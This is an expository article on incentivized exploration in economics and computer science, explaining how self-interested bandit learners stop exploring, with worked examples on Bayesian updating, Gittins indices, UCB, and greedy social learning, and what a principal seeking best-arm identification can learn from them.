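# Self-interested learners who stop exploring, and what a principal can learn from them

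## Options, learners and a principal who needs their data

Economists and computer scientists study a problem called *incentivized exploration*, in which one party needs information about several options but cannot try them. The people who can try them choose for their own benefit and lose interest in an option once another looks better. Researchers study when these people stop exploring, how much information is lost as a result, and how much payments, advice or changes in who sees whose results can help.

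Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents*, describe a company that can manufacture several products and wants to find the one that suits the market best. It gives all of them to a group of users for a trial period and observes what they use. The users don't yet know what they like, so at first they try different products, and the company learns about all of them. Then each user settles on a favourite and has little reason to use the others again. The company now gets little data on those other products, though it may still be unsure which product is best. The same could happen to a phone company that tests channels on the clients of an area, or to a video site that tests features on prospective users.

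Economists call the company the *principal*, the party that wants the information but can't produce it. The users are *agents*, who choose for themselves and keep whatever benefit they get.

### The agent's problem

The standard model of a user's problem is the *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them and doesn't know which pays best. Each option is an *arm*, and choosing it once is a *pull*. A pull gives the user a reward, which is also one observation of that arm. The user wants to know the arm's average reward, but rewards vary from pull to pull, so one pull is weak evidence of it. A pull also reveals nothing about the other arms, and Slivkins (2021) traces the need for exploration to this in *Exploration and Persuasion*.

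Suppose a user can choose between two products, A and B. She has used A for years and knows that it satisfies her 60 percent of the time. B is new, and she thinks it is equally likely to be a good product, which would satisfy her 80 percent of the time, or a bad one, which would satisfy her 30 percent of the time. If a satisfying use counts as 1 and any other as 0, A has an expected value of 0.60 per use and B has an expected value of 0.55, the average of 0.80 and 0.30.

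If she tries B, the result changes her belief by Bayes' rule. Write $q$ for the probability she gives to B being good. After a success the new probability is

$$q' = \frac{0.8\,q}{0.8\,q + 0.3\,(1-q)}$$

and after a failure 0.2 and 0.7 take the places of 0.8 and 0.3. Starting from one half, a success lifts $q$ to 73 percent and a failure drops it to 22 percent, so that B is now worth 0.66 or 0.41 per use. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, put the same rule to work for a seller who has just made or missed a sale and wonders which of two demand curves she is facing.

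Should she try B at all? It depends on how many uses she has ahead of her. With one use she should take A. With two, she can take A both times and expect 1.20. Or she can try B and then use whichever product looks better. The trial itself is worth 0.55. After it she has a 55 percent chance of continuing with B at 0.66 and a 45 percent chance of going back to A at 0.60, which averages 0.635. That makes 1.185, slightly less than she gets by leaving B alone. With three uses the trial pays, because the information now serves her twice: 0.55 plus twice 0.635 is 1.82, against 1.80 for staying with A. (She can do a little better still by dropping B if it fails her on the second use.)

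A learner engages in *exploitation* when she uses A because it looks best on present evidence, and in *exploration* when she tries B for what she may learn, even though A looks better. Bergemann and Välimäki (2008) say in *Bandit Problems* that economists took such an interest in a gambling puzzle because of the tension between the two.

A *myopic agent* considers only the reward of her present choice, so she never tries B, however many uses she has left. A *long-lived agent* chooses many times and values what she will know later, so she may explore without being asked. Shi and colleagues point out that almost all earlier work on incentivized exploration assumed myopic agents, each of whom makes one choice and leaves. The company gets no trials of B from myopic copies of this user unless it somehow changes their minds, whereas a long-lived copy tries B at least once without any persuasion.

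The usual measure of how well an agent does is *regret*, the reward lost by comparison with always pulling the best arm. Over $T$ pulls it comes to

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward. If B is in fact good, a user who stays with A loses 0.20 per use, and a hundred uses leave her with a regret of 20. If B is bad, staying with A costs her nothing and each use of B costs 0.30. The user herself can't work out her regret, since she doesn't know which of these cases she is in. It is a yardstick for an outside observer who does know, and a good learning rule keeps regret low in both cases.

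### What the company wants instead

The company's task is *best-arm identification*. It wants to name the best product with a set confidence, say 95 percent, and does not count the rewards users earn during the trial. Shi and colleagues explain that an agent cares about her cumulative benefits, while the principal cares about the final answer, which it can keep using after the trial ends.

The two aims do not coincide even when the user and the company face the same products and would rank them in the same way, as the small example shows. Suppose the user with three uses tries B and it fails. Her belief in B falls to 22 percent and she goes back to A for the rest of the trial. She is right to do so, because even if she tried B again and it worked, her belief would rise only to 43 percent, B would be worth 0.52, and she would still take A for her last use. No result from a second try would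 change what she does, so its information has no value for her.

Further trials of B are valuable to the company. If it named A as the better product now, it would have more than a one in five chance of being wrong. To bring that chance below one in twenty, it would need to see B fail at least twice more, and a user who tried B would expect to give up 0.19 on the first of those uses and 0.26 on the next. A user with hundreds of uses ahead of her would keep trying B for longer. But she too would stop once her belief in B fell low enough, and that threshold would depend on her own patience, not on the company's 95 percent standard.

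Differences in taste widen the gap. The company has to choose one product for everybody, and Shi and colleagues define the best product as the one with the highest average reward across the users in the trial. In their example, there are two users and three products. The first user gets average rewards of 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01, and the second gets 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89. Averaged over both users, the products score 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, so the company should pick the middle one. But each user homes in on her own favourite, so the two of them produce little data on the middle product, which the company most needs to measure.

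Shi and colleagues simulated this trial with 100,000 rounds, and a company that only watched named the middle product 53 percent of the time. That figure shouldn't be taken as typical. The example has just two users, and a margin of 0.02 separates the best product from the others, which makes it a hard instance, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. But the conflict can also arise in less extreme cases. Any product that most people rank second can be the best on average, and self-interested users won't choose it. The people in the trial may also differ from the company's future customers, a sampling problem that Shi and colleagues leave for later work.

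### Who sees whose results

The examples so far have involved one or two users and a company observing them. If a hundred people with the same tastes and beliefs as the user above choose between products A and B, the outcome depends heavily on how long each person stays and what she can see of the others.

Suppose each user has three uses and sees only her own results. Then each tries B once for her own benefit, and the company collects a hundred trials of B without asking anyone, which is ample to tell an 80 percent product from a 30 percent one. Shi and colleagues study long-lived agents like these, who learn alone. Their company sees every choice and every reward. It can't choose for the users, but before each choice it can announce a bonus to a particular user for taking a particular product. It also knows how long the trial period will last, which the users don't. Shi and colleagues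 propose that the company spend half the trial period watching and pay bonuses only after that. It helps the company here that everyone has the same tastes. With the two opposed users of the last example, the trials it gets without paying are mostly of the wrong products.

Suppose instead that each person has a single use and can read the results of everyone who came before. The first person takes A, because 0.60 is higher than 0.55. B still has no record, so the next person faces the same choice and also takes A, and the hundredth still gives B even odds of being good. Short-stay agents who inherit a public record can go on like this forever. Online shopping is somewhat similar. In *Risky Business*, a University of Southern California article on research into the problem, Concialdi (2015) asks readers to imagine shopping for a camera on Amazon, where a few models have many reviews and most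 have hardly any, and to consider how much it would take to make them buy a model with hardly any reviews.

A principal who shares a public record with the agents knows nothing that they don't, so she has to influence them with money, by making B cheaper. If she alone sees the record, she can also choose what to tell each newcomer. She can recommend B but can't make anyone follow the recommendation, and agents who know how she operates will allow for the possibility that she is experimenting on them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) give the navigation service Waze as an example in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*. Its president and co-founder admitted that Waze sometimes sends a driver down a route because it lacks information about that route. Waze has to do this sparingly, or drivers will leave.

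The principal in these short-stay models usually has a different aim too. Kremer and colleagues, like Slivkins, give her the goal of a high total reward for all arriving agents, so she does count the reward they lose by exploring. The conflict is between each agent and everyone who arrives later. A scheme that achieves a high total reward may not be the one that identifies the best arm soonest, so results about one aim need further argument before they apply to the other.

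Finally, suppose everyone has three uses again and can see all the results. A user who expects somebody else to try B today does better to stay with A, because she gets 0.60 instead of 0.55 and learns as much from the trial as the person who made it. Each of the hundred users would therefore prefer that someone else go first. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), describes the usual model of long-lived agents who watch one another. The players have identical copies of a slot machine and see every choice and outcome, so they all hold the same belief about it.

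The basic version of that model has no principal. If it had one, she would see what the players see, and one obvious thing she could control is how much they see of each other. Hörner and Skrzypacz discuss cases where players see only part of what others do or learn. Consumers see what other people buy but not how much they enjoy it, and co-authors see each other's output but not the effort behind it. Actual trials will often combine features of different models. Testers who are supposed to work alone talk to each other, and a shopper who buys one camera may later buy another.

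### Where the models come from

The bandit problem in its present form goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in the early 1950s. In economics the work begins with Rothschild (1974), who treated the prices a seller might charge as the arms in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. As Harrison and colleagues put it, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the true demand for her product eventually. Rothschild found that a seller with a finite list of prices may never learn it. Theorists are still extending this result, and *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller who can charge any price within a range. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied many learners who face the same bandit and learn from one another's experiments. Information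 then becomes a public good and people free-ride on it, but Bolton and Harris found that learners also have a reason to experiment more, because doing so brings forward the experiments of others. Two papers in 2014 added a principal. Kremer and colleagues gave each agent one turn, which removes free-riding, and asked what a planner who alone knows the past should reveal. (Slivkins credits Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner, whose working paper dates from 2013, with introducing the problem alongside them.) In *Incentivizing Exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) let the principal pay agents instead, with applications that included funding agencies that want scientists to take on risky research. Both papers assumed myopic agents. Shi and colleagues kept the payments but returned to agents who stay long enough to want some exploration for themselves.

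## When a single learner stops trying an option

A user who knows she has three uses left can work out when further trials of product B are no longer worthwhile. Most learners don't know which use will be their last. Economists usually model such a learner as discounting the future, and at some point she drops an uncertain option for good. Statisticians and computer scientists usually give her a rule that has to work whatever the options turn out to be. Under such a rule, she keeps trying a poor option, but more and more rarely.

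### Giving up for good

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) uses a model simple enough to calculate the exact stopping point. The learner has a safe arm, which pays a known amount $s$ per unit of time, and a risky arm, which is either good or bad. A bad risky arm never pays, while a good one pays lump sums at random times. These arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ per unit of time and pay an average of $g$ per unit of time, where $g > s$. The first payment, or *breakthrough*, proves that the arm is good, and the learner stays with it from then on. Before a breakthrough, she can't tell a bad arm from a good one that hasn't paid yet.

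Suppose a researcher can earn 1 a year from routine work or spend her time on a new method. If the method is sound, it produces a result about once a year, and each result is worth 2. So $s = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $g = 2$. She discounts the future at a rate of $r = 0.25$ a year, so a payoff a year from now is worth about 22 percent less to her than the same payoff today. That is a high rate, but it can also reflect the chance that she changes jobs or loses her funding.

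Write $p$ for the probability she gives to the method being sound. If she works on it for a short time $dt$, a sound method produces a breakthrough with probability $\lambda\,dt$. When nothing happens, Bayes' rule gives

$$p + dp = \frac{p\,(1-\lambda\,dt)}{1-p+p\,(1-\lambda\,dt)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda p(1-p).$$

The odds against the method, $(1-p)/p$, grow by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$ over a time $t$ without success. If the learner starts at even odds and $\lambda$ is 1 per year, they reach about 2.7 to 1 after one year without success and 7.4 to 1 after two.

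While she works on the method she gives up $s$ and expects $gp$, so exploring costs her $s - gp$ per unit of time. A myopic researcher quits as soon as this cost is positive, which happens when $p$ falls below $s/g$, or one half. A long-lived researcher also counts what she may learn. Let $u(p)$ be the value of her position, expressed as a payoff per unit of time. A breakthrough, which comes at rate $\lambda p$, lifts that value from $u(p)$ to $g$ for good, and a permanent gain of 1 per unit of time is worth $1/r$ today. If no breakthrough comes, her belief slips and her position loses a little value. Cripps and colleagues put the two effects together in the expected benefit of exploring,

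$$b(p) = \frac{\lambda p}{r}\,\bigl[\,g - u(p) - (1-p)\,u'(p)\,\bigr],$$

and she continues for as long as $b(p)$ exceeds the cost.

At the belief $p^*$ where she quits, her position is worth exactly what the safe arm pays, so $u(p^*) = s$. The slope $u'(p^*)$ must also be zero, because otherwise she could gain by quitting slightly earlier or later. Setting benefit equal to cost then gives $\lambda p^*(g-s)/r = s - gp^*$, and solving for the cut-off belief gives

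$$p^* = \frac{rs}{(r+\lambda)(g-s)+rs}.$$

The researcher's cut-off belief is 1/6. At that belief, another year on the method would cost her 2/3 in lost earnings. Breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 1/6 a year, and one would raise her income by 1 a year forever, which is worth 4 today. Her expected gain from the extra year is therefore 1/6 × 4 = 2/3, so she breaks even.

She starts at even odds and quits when the odds reach 5 to 1 against, which takes $\ln 5$, or 1.61 years. A sound method has a $e^{-1.61} = 1/5$ chance of producing nothing in that time. Out of ten researchers like her, five have a bad method and quit, four have a sound method and break through, and one has a sound method but quits. So one quitter in six has abandoned a sound method, which matches the cut-off belief of 1/6.

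Quitting can still be wise. At even odds, she would earn 1 a year on average if she committed for life to either kind of work. Under Cripps and colleagues' formula for $u(p)$, her position is worth 1.27 a year, and the extra 0.27 comes from her freedom to drop the method if the results disappoint her.

Patience delays quitting, but not by much. The table keeps everything else as above and changes only the discount rate.

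| Discount rate | Cut-off belief | Years until she quits | Chance of abandoning a sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.69 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 1/6 | 1.61 | 1/5 |
| 0.05 | 1/22 | 3.04 | 1/21 |
| 0.01 | 1/102 | 4.62 | 1/101 |

In this example the odds against the method when she quits are $1 + 1/r$, so she spends time $\ln(1+1/r)$ on it. A researcher whose discount rate is a hundredth of hers explores less than seven times as long.

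Whether the learner stops also depends on the kind of news she can receive. In the case above, she becomes discouraged when no news arrives. Hörner and Skrzypacz contrast this with a risky arm where the news is a breakdown, as with a machine that may have a faulty design. Each day without a breakdown then makes her more confident, and she continues until one occurs. If only bad arms break down, she never abandons a good arm once she has started using it, so her only possible mistake is to be too pessimistic to try it.

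### Incomplete learning

The exponential bandit is a continuous-time version of the bandit that Rothschild used for a seller who doesn't know demand. A seller who has bad luck with one price moves to another and then sees no more sales at the first price, so she can't correct her mistake. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, which means that, with positive probability, even a learner who chooses optimally never finds out which arm is best.

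Later work showed that the result doesn't depend on Rothschild's particular set-up. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for discounted bandits with many arms. The data are "endogenous" because the learner's own choices produce them. Banks and Sundaram had shown in 1992 that whenever an optimal strategy calls for an arm, the learner may keep to that arm for ever. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) cites this result as a characteristic of discounting. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general decision problem and found that the learner's beliefs always settle eventually, though not always on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases.

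The result requires discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) calls it a myth that optimal bandit rules lead to incomplete learning in general, and cites a 1981 proof by Frank Kelly that learning is complete without discounting. The table is consistent with this, since the cut-off belief and the chance of a mistake both fall towards zero as $r$ does.

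With several risky arms, one cut-off is not enough. Researchers knew of this problem in the 1940s and found it very hard. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that it so exhausted Allied analysts that someone suggested dropping it over Germany. John Gittins solved the discounted version in the 1970s. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) explains that, in his solution, the learner computes a number for each arm, now known as the *Gittins index*, and pulls the arm with the highest index.

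The index is the best ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the learner can get from an arm if she chooses well when to stop, according to *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024). It is also a break-even rent, the charge per pull at which she would do best never to start. For the exponential bandit, it is the safe payoff that would leave her indifferent between the two arms. Solving the cut-off formula for $s$ gives

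$$G(p) = \frac{(r+\lambda)\,g\,p}{r+\lambda p}.$$

At even odds, the researcher's method pays 1 a year on average, but its index is 1.67 because the index includes the value of what she may learn. The index falls as she works without success. After 1.61 years it reaches 1, the payoff from routine work, and she quits.

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) also describe uses of the index in queues and search problems, but they note that it is exactly optimal only for a limited set of problems. That set excludes bandits with a fixed number of pulls and no discounting. Even so, in the simulations of *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), learners who used a version of the index on such bandits behaved almost exactly like optimal ones when they had two arms and a short horizon.

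### Trying less and less often

If the researcher's method is sound, there is a one in five chance that she abandons it and then loses 1 a year forever. Her expected regret therefore grows by about 0.2 a year, without limit. She accepts this because she discounts distant losses to almost nothing. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that by discounting rewards they depart from most of the bandit literature in computer science and operations research. Much of that literature gives a loss in the thousandth round the same weight as a loss in the first. Jacko traces one branch of it to Herbert Robbins and Tze Leung Lai, who put eventually finding the better arm ahead of what the learner earns along the way.

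Lai and Robbins called a strategy *consistent* if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds $T$, on every bandit problem. Regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ is too fast, and so is regret that grows like $T^{0.01}$. In 1985 they proved that a learner with such a strategy must keep trying the inferior arms. If $N_k(T)$ is the number of times she pulls an inferior arm $k$ in $T$ rounds, then

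$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]}{\log T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k,\mu^*)}.$$

In words, once $T$ is large she pulls the arm on average at least $\log T$ times, divided by a number that measures how easily she can tell it from the best arm. That number is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

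It measures how much evidence one pull of an arm with rate $a$ provides, on average, against the hypothesis that its rate is $b$.

Suppose product A satisfies the user 60 percent of the time and product B satisfies her 30 percent of the time, but as far as she knows B's rate could be anything. The divergence is 0.184, so the bound is $5.4\ln T$, or about 38 uses of B in the first thousand and 75 in the first million. If B satisfied her 50 percent of the time, it would be harder to tell from A, so the divergence would fall to 0.020 and the bound would rise to about 340 uses in the first thousand and 680 in the first million. These figures are only a guide, because the bound holds in the limit and a consistent learner could fall below it for a while.

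She can't simply stop once she is fairly sure, because the option she neglects could still be the best one. The proof in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) uses a second problem in which it is. For products A and B, the second problem keeps each result of B with probability 3/7 and otherwise replaces it with a success. This altered B satisfies her 70 percent of the time, so it is better than A. Yet with probability $(3/7)^n$, $n$ uses of it look exactly like $n$ uses of the original B.

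Suppose her rule makes her give up on the original B after five bad results in a row, which happens about 17 percent of the time. For the doctored product, that probability is multiplied by $(3/7)^5$, which gives about 0.24 percent. When this happens, she abandons the better product and loses 0.1 on every later use. Her expected regret on the second problem is therefore at least about $0.00024\,T$, less a small constant, and grows in proportion to $T$. To limit this regret, she must make $(3/7)^n$ shrink as $T$ grows, where $n$ is the number of bad results before she gives up, so $n$ must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$.

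Jung and colleagues prove this for any learner who relies on her own results and whose regret on every problem is at most of order $T^{1-\epsilon}$, for some positive $\epsilon$. This condition is much weaker than consistency. They also assume that the best arm doesn't give the highest possible reward, because no doctored arm could beat one that did. The theorem gives the order of growth but not the sharp constant of Lai and Robbins.

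The argument depends on the words "on every problem". A learner who gives some probability to each problem can accept a poor result on an unlikely one, which consistency rules out. Consistency is therefore an assumption about how people behave that doesn't follow from self-interest alone.

### How often a UCB learner returns

The best-known rule of this kind is *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound. For each arm the learner takes the average reward so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Then she pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, she chooses the arm $k$ that maximizes

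$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the arm's average so far, $N_k$ is the number of times she has pulled it, and $\alpha$ sets how much she explores. A typical choice is $\alpha = 2$. An arm's bonus shrinks when she pulls it and creeps up when she doesn't, because $\log t$ keeps rising. UCB is an index rule like that of Gittins, and according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, approximations to the Gittins index led researchers to new rules that they could study without any prior beliefs.

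If the user follows this rule with the 60 and 30 percent products, then after a million uses she has used A so often that its bonus is negligible. She returns to B whenever B's bonus exceeds the 0.30 difference between them, which gives about 300 uses of B in the first million. Each further use of B requires $t$ to grow by roughly 4.6 percent. By this calculation, she returns to B about every 50 rounds around the thousandth round, and about every 46,000 rounds around the millionth.

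This is an estimate of typical behaviour. Someone who watches her would also like to know how few uses of B there could be. Jung and colleagues prove a minimum that holds on every run, however the luck falls. With $k$ arms and any number $\eta$ greater than 2, once $t$ is large enough a UCB learner has pulled each arm at least

$$\frac{\alpha\ln t}{2\eta^2k^2}$$

times. Their $\alpha$ is twice that of Shi and colleagues for the same rule. The proof rests on the fact that rewards have a limited range. If she has pulled one arm far less than the others, its bonus eventually outweighs any difference in average rewards, even if that arm has given her nothing but failures. The guarantee is certain but small. For the user with two products it comes to fewer than two uses of B in a million.

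Shi and colleagues prove a bound that takes account of how far an arm falls short of the best one. If $\Delta_k$ is that gap and $K$ the number of arms, then over a sufficiently long horizon $T$ a UCB learner pulls every arm at least

$$\frac{(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{1.5})^2\,\log(T/2)}{4\Delta_k^2}$$

times, with probability at least $1 - 2K/T$. This is more useful to an onlooker than a bound on the average, because she sees only one run. It also shows that arms close to the best get many more pulls, as in the Lai-Robbins bound. But the constant is again very low. When $\alpha = 1.5$ the bound is zero, and with $\alpha = 2$ it guarantees the user's product B one or two uses in a million, against the 300 or so that she is likely to make. The two theorems establish how the record grows, and they greatly understate its size.

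Self-interested people may not explore as much as UCB requires. Jacko computed exactly how several rules perform over moderate horizons and found that UCB with standard settings had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal plan. A well-informed agent would therefore explore less. In one case, with success rates of 70 and 90 percent, the optimal plan's regret did not rise as the horizon grew from 660 to 1,200 rounds. With two arms, regret is the gap in success rates multiplied by the expected pulls of the worse arm, so those pulls didn't increase either. Lai and Robbins describe what happens in the long run, and a trial of a thousand rounds may be too short to show it.

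### The record each learner leaves

Suppose a company watches the researcher and wants to be 95 percent sure that her method doesn't work before giving up on it. If the company starts from even odds, the odds against the method must reach 19 to 1, which takes $\ln 19$, or 2.94, years of work without a breakthrough. She stops after 1.61 years, so the company's belief that the method works stays at 1/6 however long it watches. The company could get the rest of the data from a more patient researcher, with a discount rate below about 0.056, or from a second researcher who tested the same method without seeing the first one's results.

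If the company watches a consistent learner instead, the record never stops growing, so the company can reach any level of confidence by waiting. The wait may be very long, though, because the number of pulls of a poor arm grows like $\log T$. To double the record on that arm, the company has to square the length of the trial, for example from a thousand rounds to a million.

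## How a succession of short-stay users stops exploring

A consistent learner keeps returning to an option that has disappointed her, but people who each choose once and then leave have no reason to. When a hundred of them chose between products A and B, nobody tried B, but that case was extreme because everybody already knew how good A was. More often both options are uncertain, and a run of bad results with one can drive people to the other, though they may still settle on the worse one.

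### The greedy rule

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models agents who arrive one at a time. Each sees the complete record of past choices and rewards, picks an arm, adds her own result to the record and leaves. In the simplest case, each agent picks the arm that looks best on that record. Together they act like a single learner who follows the *greedy rule*, which is to always exploit and never explore.

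Slivkins gives a simple example of how exploration stops. Two arms, say two restaurants, give fixed rewards, so one pull reveals an arm's value. The first restaurant is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.7 per visit, which averages 0.6. The second is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1.0, which averages 0.55. The first diner goes to the first restaurant and reports what she found. If it was worth 0.5, the next diner tries the second, and from then on everyone knows which is better. If it was worth 0.7, nobody ever tries the second, though there is an even chance that it is worth 1.0.

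In that second case, a diner who tried the other restaurant would expect to lose 0.15. Every later diner would gain 0.15 on average, because half the time they would all move to a restaurant that is better by 0.3. If a hundred diners are still to come, their total expected gain is a hundred times the first diner's expected loss, but the diner who takes that loss gets none of the gain.

When rewards vary from pull to pull, low rewards from the first arm can change agents' minds, but Slivkins proves that they may still never try the second. Let $\mu_1^0$ and $\mu_2^0$ be the average rewards that agents initially expect from the two arms, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\mu_1^0$ the higher. Then with probability at least $\mu_1^0-\mu_2^0$, no agent ever tries the second arm, however many arrive.

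The proof follows a single number, the first arm's lead over the second given the record $H_t$ so far:

$$Z_t = \mathbb{E}[\mu_1-\mu_2 \mid H_t].$$

Agents take the first arm as long as the lead is positive. The lead moves up and down with the results, but its expected change is always zero. If agents expected tomorrow's evidence to raise it, they would already have raised it today. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*.

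Now stop the clock when somebody first tries the second arm, or after the last agent if nobody does. By a standard result, the optional stopping theorem, the average value of a martingale at such a moment equals its starting value, here $\mu_1^0-\mu_2^0$. If somebody has just tried the second arm, the lead was zero or less when she chose it. If nobody has, the lead is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Writing $\tau$ for the moment when the clock stops, we get

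$$\mu_1^0-\mu_2^0 = \mathbb{E}[Z_\tau] \;\le\; 0\cdot\Pr[\text{tried}] + 1\cdot\Pr[\text{never tried}],$$

so the probability that nobody tries the second arm is at least as large as the initial lead.

In the restaurant example, the lead starts at 0.05, and the first visit moves it to 0.15 or −0.05 with equal probability, which average to 0.05, as they should. Diners ignore the second restaurant with probability 1/2, ten times the probability the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is weak here because the lead never gets close to 1.

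Ignoring the second arm does no harm if it really is worse. To get from neglect to regret, Slivkins assumes that the qualities of the two arms are independent. Whether anyone tries the second arm then depends only on the first arm's quality and results. When nobody tries it, the second arm is therefore just as likely to be excellent as it was at the start. Choose a number $\alpha$ so small that the first arm's average reward reaches $1-2\alpha$ with a probability of at most half the initial lead. With a probability of at least the other half, nobody tries the second arm and the first arm's average is below $1-2\alpha$. If the second arm's average is above $1-\alpha$, every agent then loses at least $\alpha$. Averaged over everything the agents thought possible at the start, regret after $T$ agents is at least

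$$T\cdot\alpha\cdot\frac{\mu_1^0-\mu_2^0}{2}\cdot\Pr[\mu_2>1-\alpha].$$

It grows in proportion to $T$, whereas a good bandit algorithm keeps regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ on every problem.

Like the theorem, the formula understates the loss. Suppose the first arm's average could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1 and the second's anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The lead starts at 0.1, $\alpha$ can be 0.02, and the formula guarantees an average loss of at least 0.00002 per agent. If both arms gave fixed rewards, the loss would be about 0.026 per agent, more than a thousand times as much.

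### Early reviews, optimists and pessimists

A seller might hope to prevent this by gathering reviews before the first customers arrive. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues give their agents $N_0$ initial results from each arm. They first consider agents who compare only average scores.

If the better arm succeeds 60 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that, after one review of each, the better arm has a bad review and the worse arm a good one. The better arm's average is then zero. The worse arm's average will always stay above zero because of its good first review, so nobody uses the better arm again.

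More reviews do not solve the problem. A hundred bad reviews in a row for the better arm are all but impossible, but much less bad luck is enough to make users abandon it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the gap $\Delta$ between the arms is small, the probability of such a *learning failure* is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so four times as many early reviews only halve this bound.

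The failure happens when two independent pieces of bad luck coincide. First, the better arm's early average falls below the worse arm's true success rate by about the usual sampling error of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. If the gap between the arms is small, this has a fair chance of happening however large $N_0$ is. Second, the worse arm's running average stays above the better arm's early average forever. The chance of this is roughly proportional to how far that early average fell below the worse arm's true rate, which gives the factor $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. The better arm then gets no more reviews, so nothing corrects its poor average.

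A gap is small here if it is below about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. For larger gaps, the bound shrinks exponentially in $N_0\Delta^2$. With success rates of 60 and 50 percent, a few dozen early reviews give little protection, but a thousand or more give a lot.

Real people do not just compare averages, so Banihashem and colleagues let an agent rate an arm anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average, where $n$ is the number of results and $\eta$ sets how far she may stray from the evidence. An optimist takes the top of this range and a pessimist the bottom. Others may favour recent reviews or choose partly at random, and the agents need not be alike. The guaranteed probability of failure falls exponentially as $\eta$ rises, but it does not fall as more agents arrive, so regret still grows in proportion to their number. UCB avoids this linear growth because its $\eta$ grows like $\log T$, but shoppers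 have no reason to become more optimistic just because more shoppers will come after them.

However pessimistic users are, their guaranteed minimum probability of failure is about the same as it is for users who compare averages. Pessimists mark down an arm more when it has fewer reviews, and the neglected arm usually has few.

A small share of optimists, however, helps a lot. They try the better arm often enough to establish how good it is, and the others then follow the record. Banihashem and colleagues prove a regret bound for such mixed crowds in which the part that grows with $T$ depends on how optimistic the optimists are, not on how many there are. If optimists are rarer, the crowd only takes longer to get started.

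### Users who make several choices

People often make more than one choice before they leave. A shopper may buy several times in a season, and a user of an AI system may try a few prompts before one works. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether such people's exploration accumulates. Each person explores a little for her own benefit and leaves the results to the next, so the record of results could in principle keep growing.

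Suppose the users with three uses each, who would all try product B if they learned alone, instead arrive one after another and read the record of earlier results. The first user tries B, and if it fails she goes back to A. The second user then starts with the same low opinion of B. Even one success would not persuade her to continue with it, so she uses A all three times, as does everyone after her. Users also abandon B for good if it succeeds once and then fails. If B is the good product, there is a 36 percent chance that users abandon it after one or two trials. Every user would have tried B without seeing the others' results, so a principal who controls the record may gain by withholding part of it.

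Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins prove that such failures can happen in a wide class of cases. In their model, each agent makes $m$ choices in a row, where $m$ is at least 2. Each of the two arms succeeds at an unknown rate, and an agent's belief about each rate is a *Beta distribution*. An agent whose belief is Beta$(a,b)$ expects a success with probability $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$, and each failure adds 1 to $b$. Using an arm takes her a little time or effort, called the *selection cost*, but she can skip a turn, which takes none.

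The value of her stay is a function of her $m$ results, minus these costs. The function can be the sum if every success counts, the maximum if she needs only one good result, or the minimum if one failure ruins everything, as it might on a drive with an autopilot. The main theorem covers any non-constant function that does not depend on the order of the results and never falls when a result improves. When $m$ is 2, it also covers functions that depend on the order, so the first use can be just a trial run.

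These agents do explore. Suppose an agent chooses an arm twice and needs both choices to succeed. Her beliefs are Beta$(2,9)$ for the first arm and Beta$(1,5)$ for the second, so she estimates an 18 percent chance of success with the first and 17 percent with the second. But a success would raise her estimate for the second arm more. Her chance of two successes in a row is $\frac{2}{11}\times\frac{3}{12}=\frac{1}{22}$ with the first arm and $\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{2}{7}=\frac{1}{21}$ with the second. If selection costs are tiny, she starts with the second arm, even though its estimated chance of success is lower.

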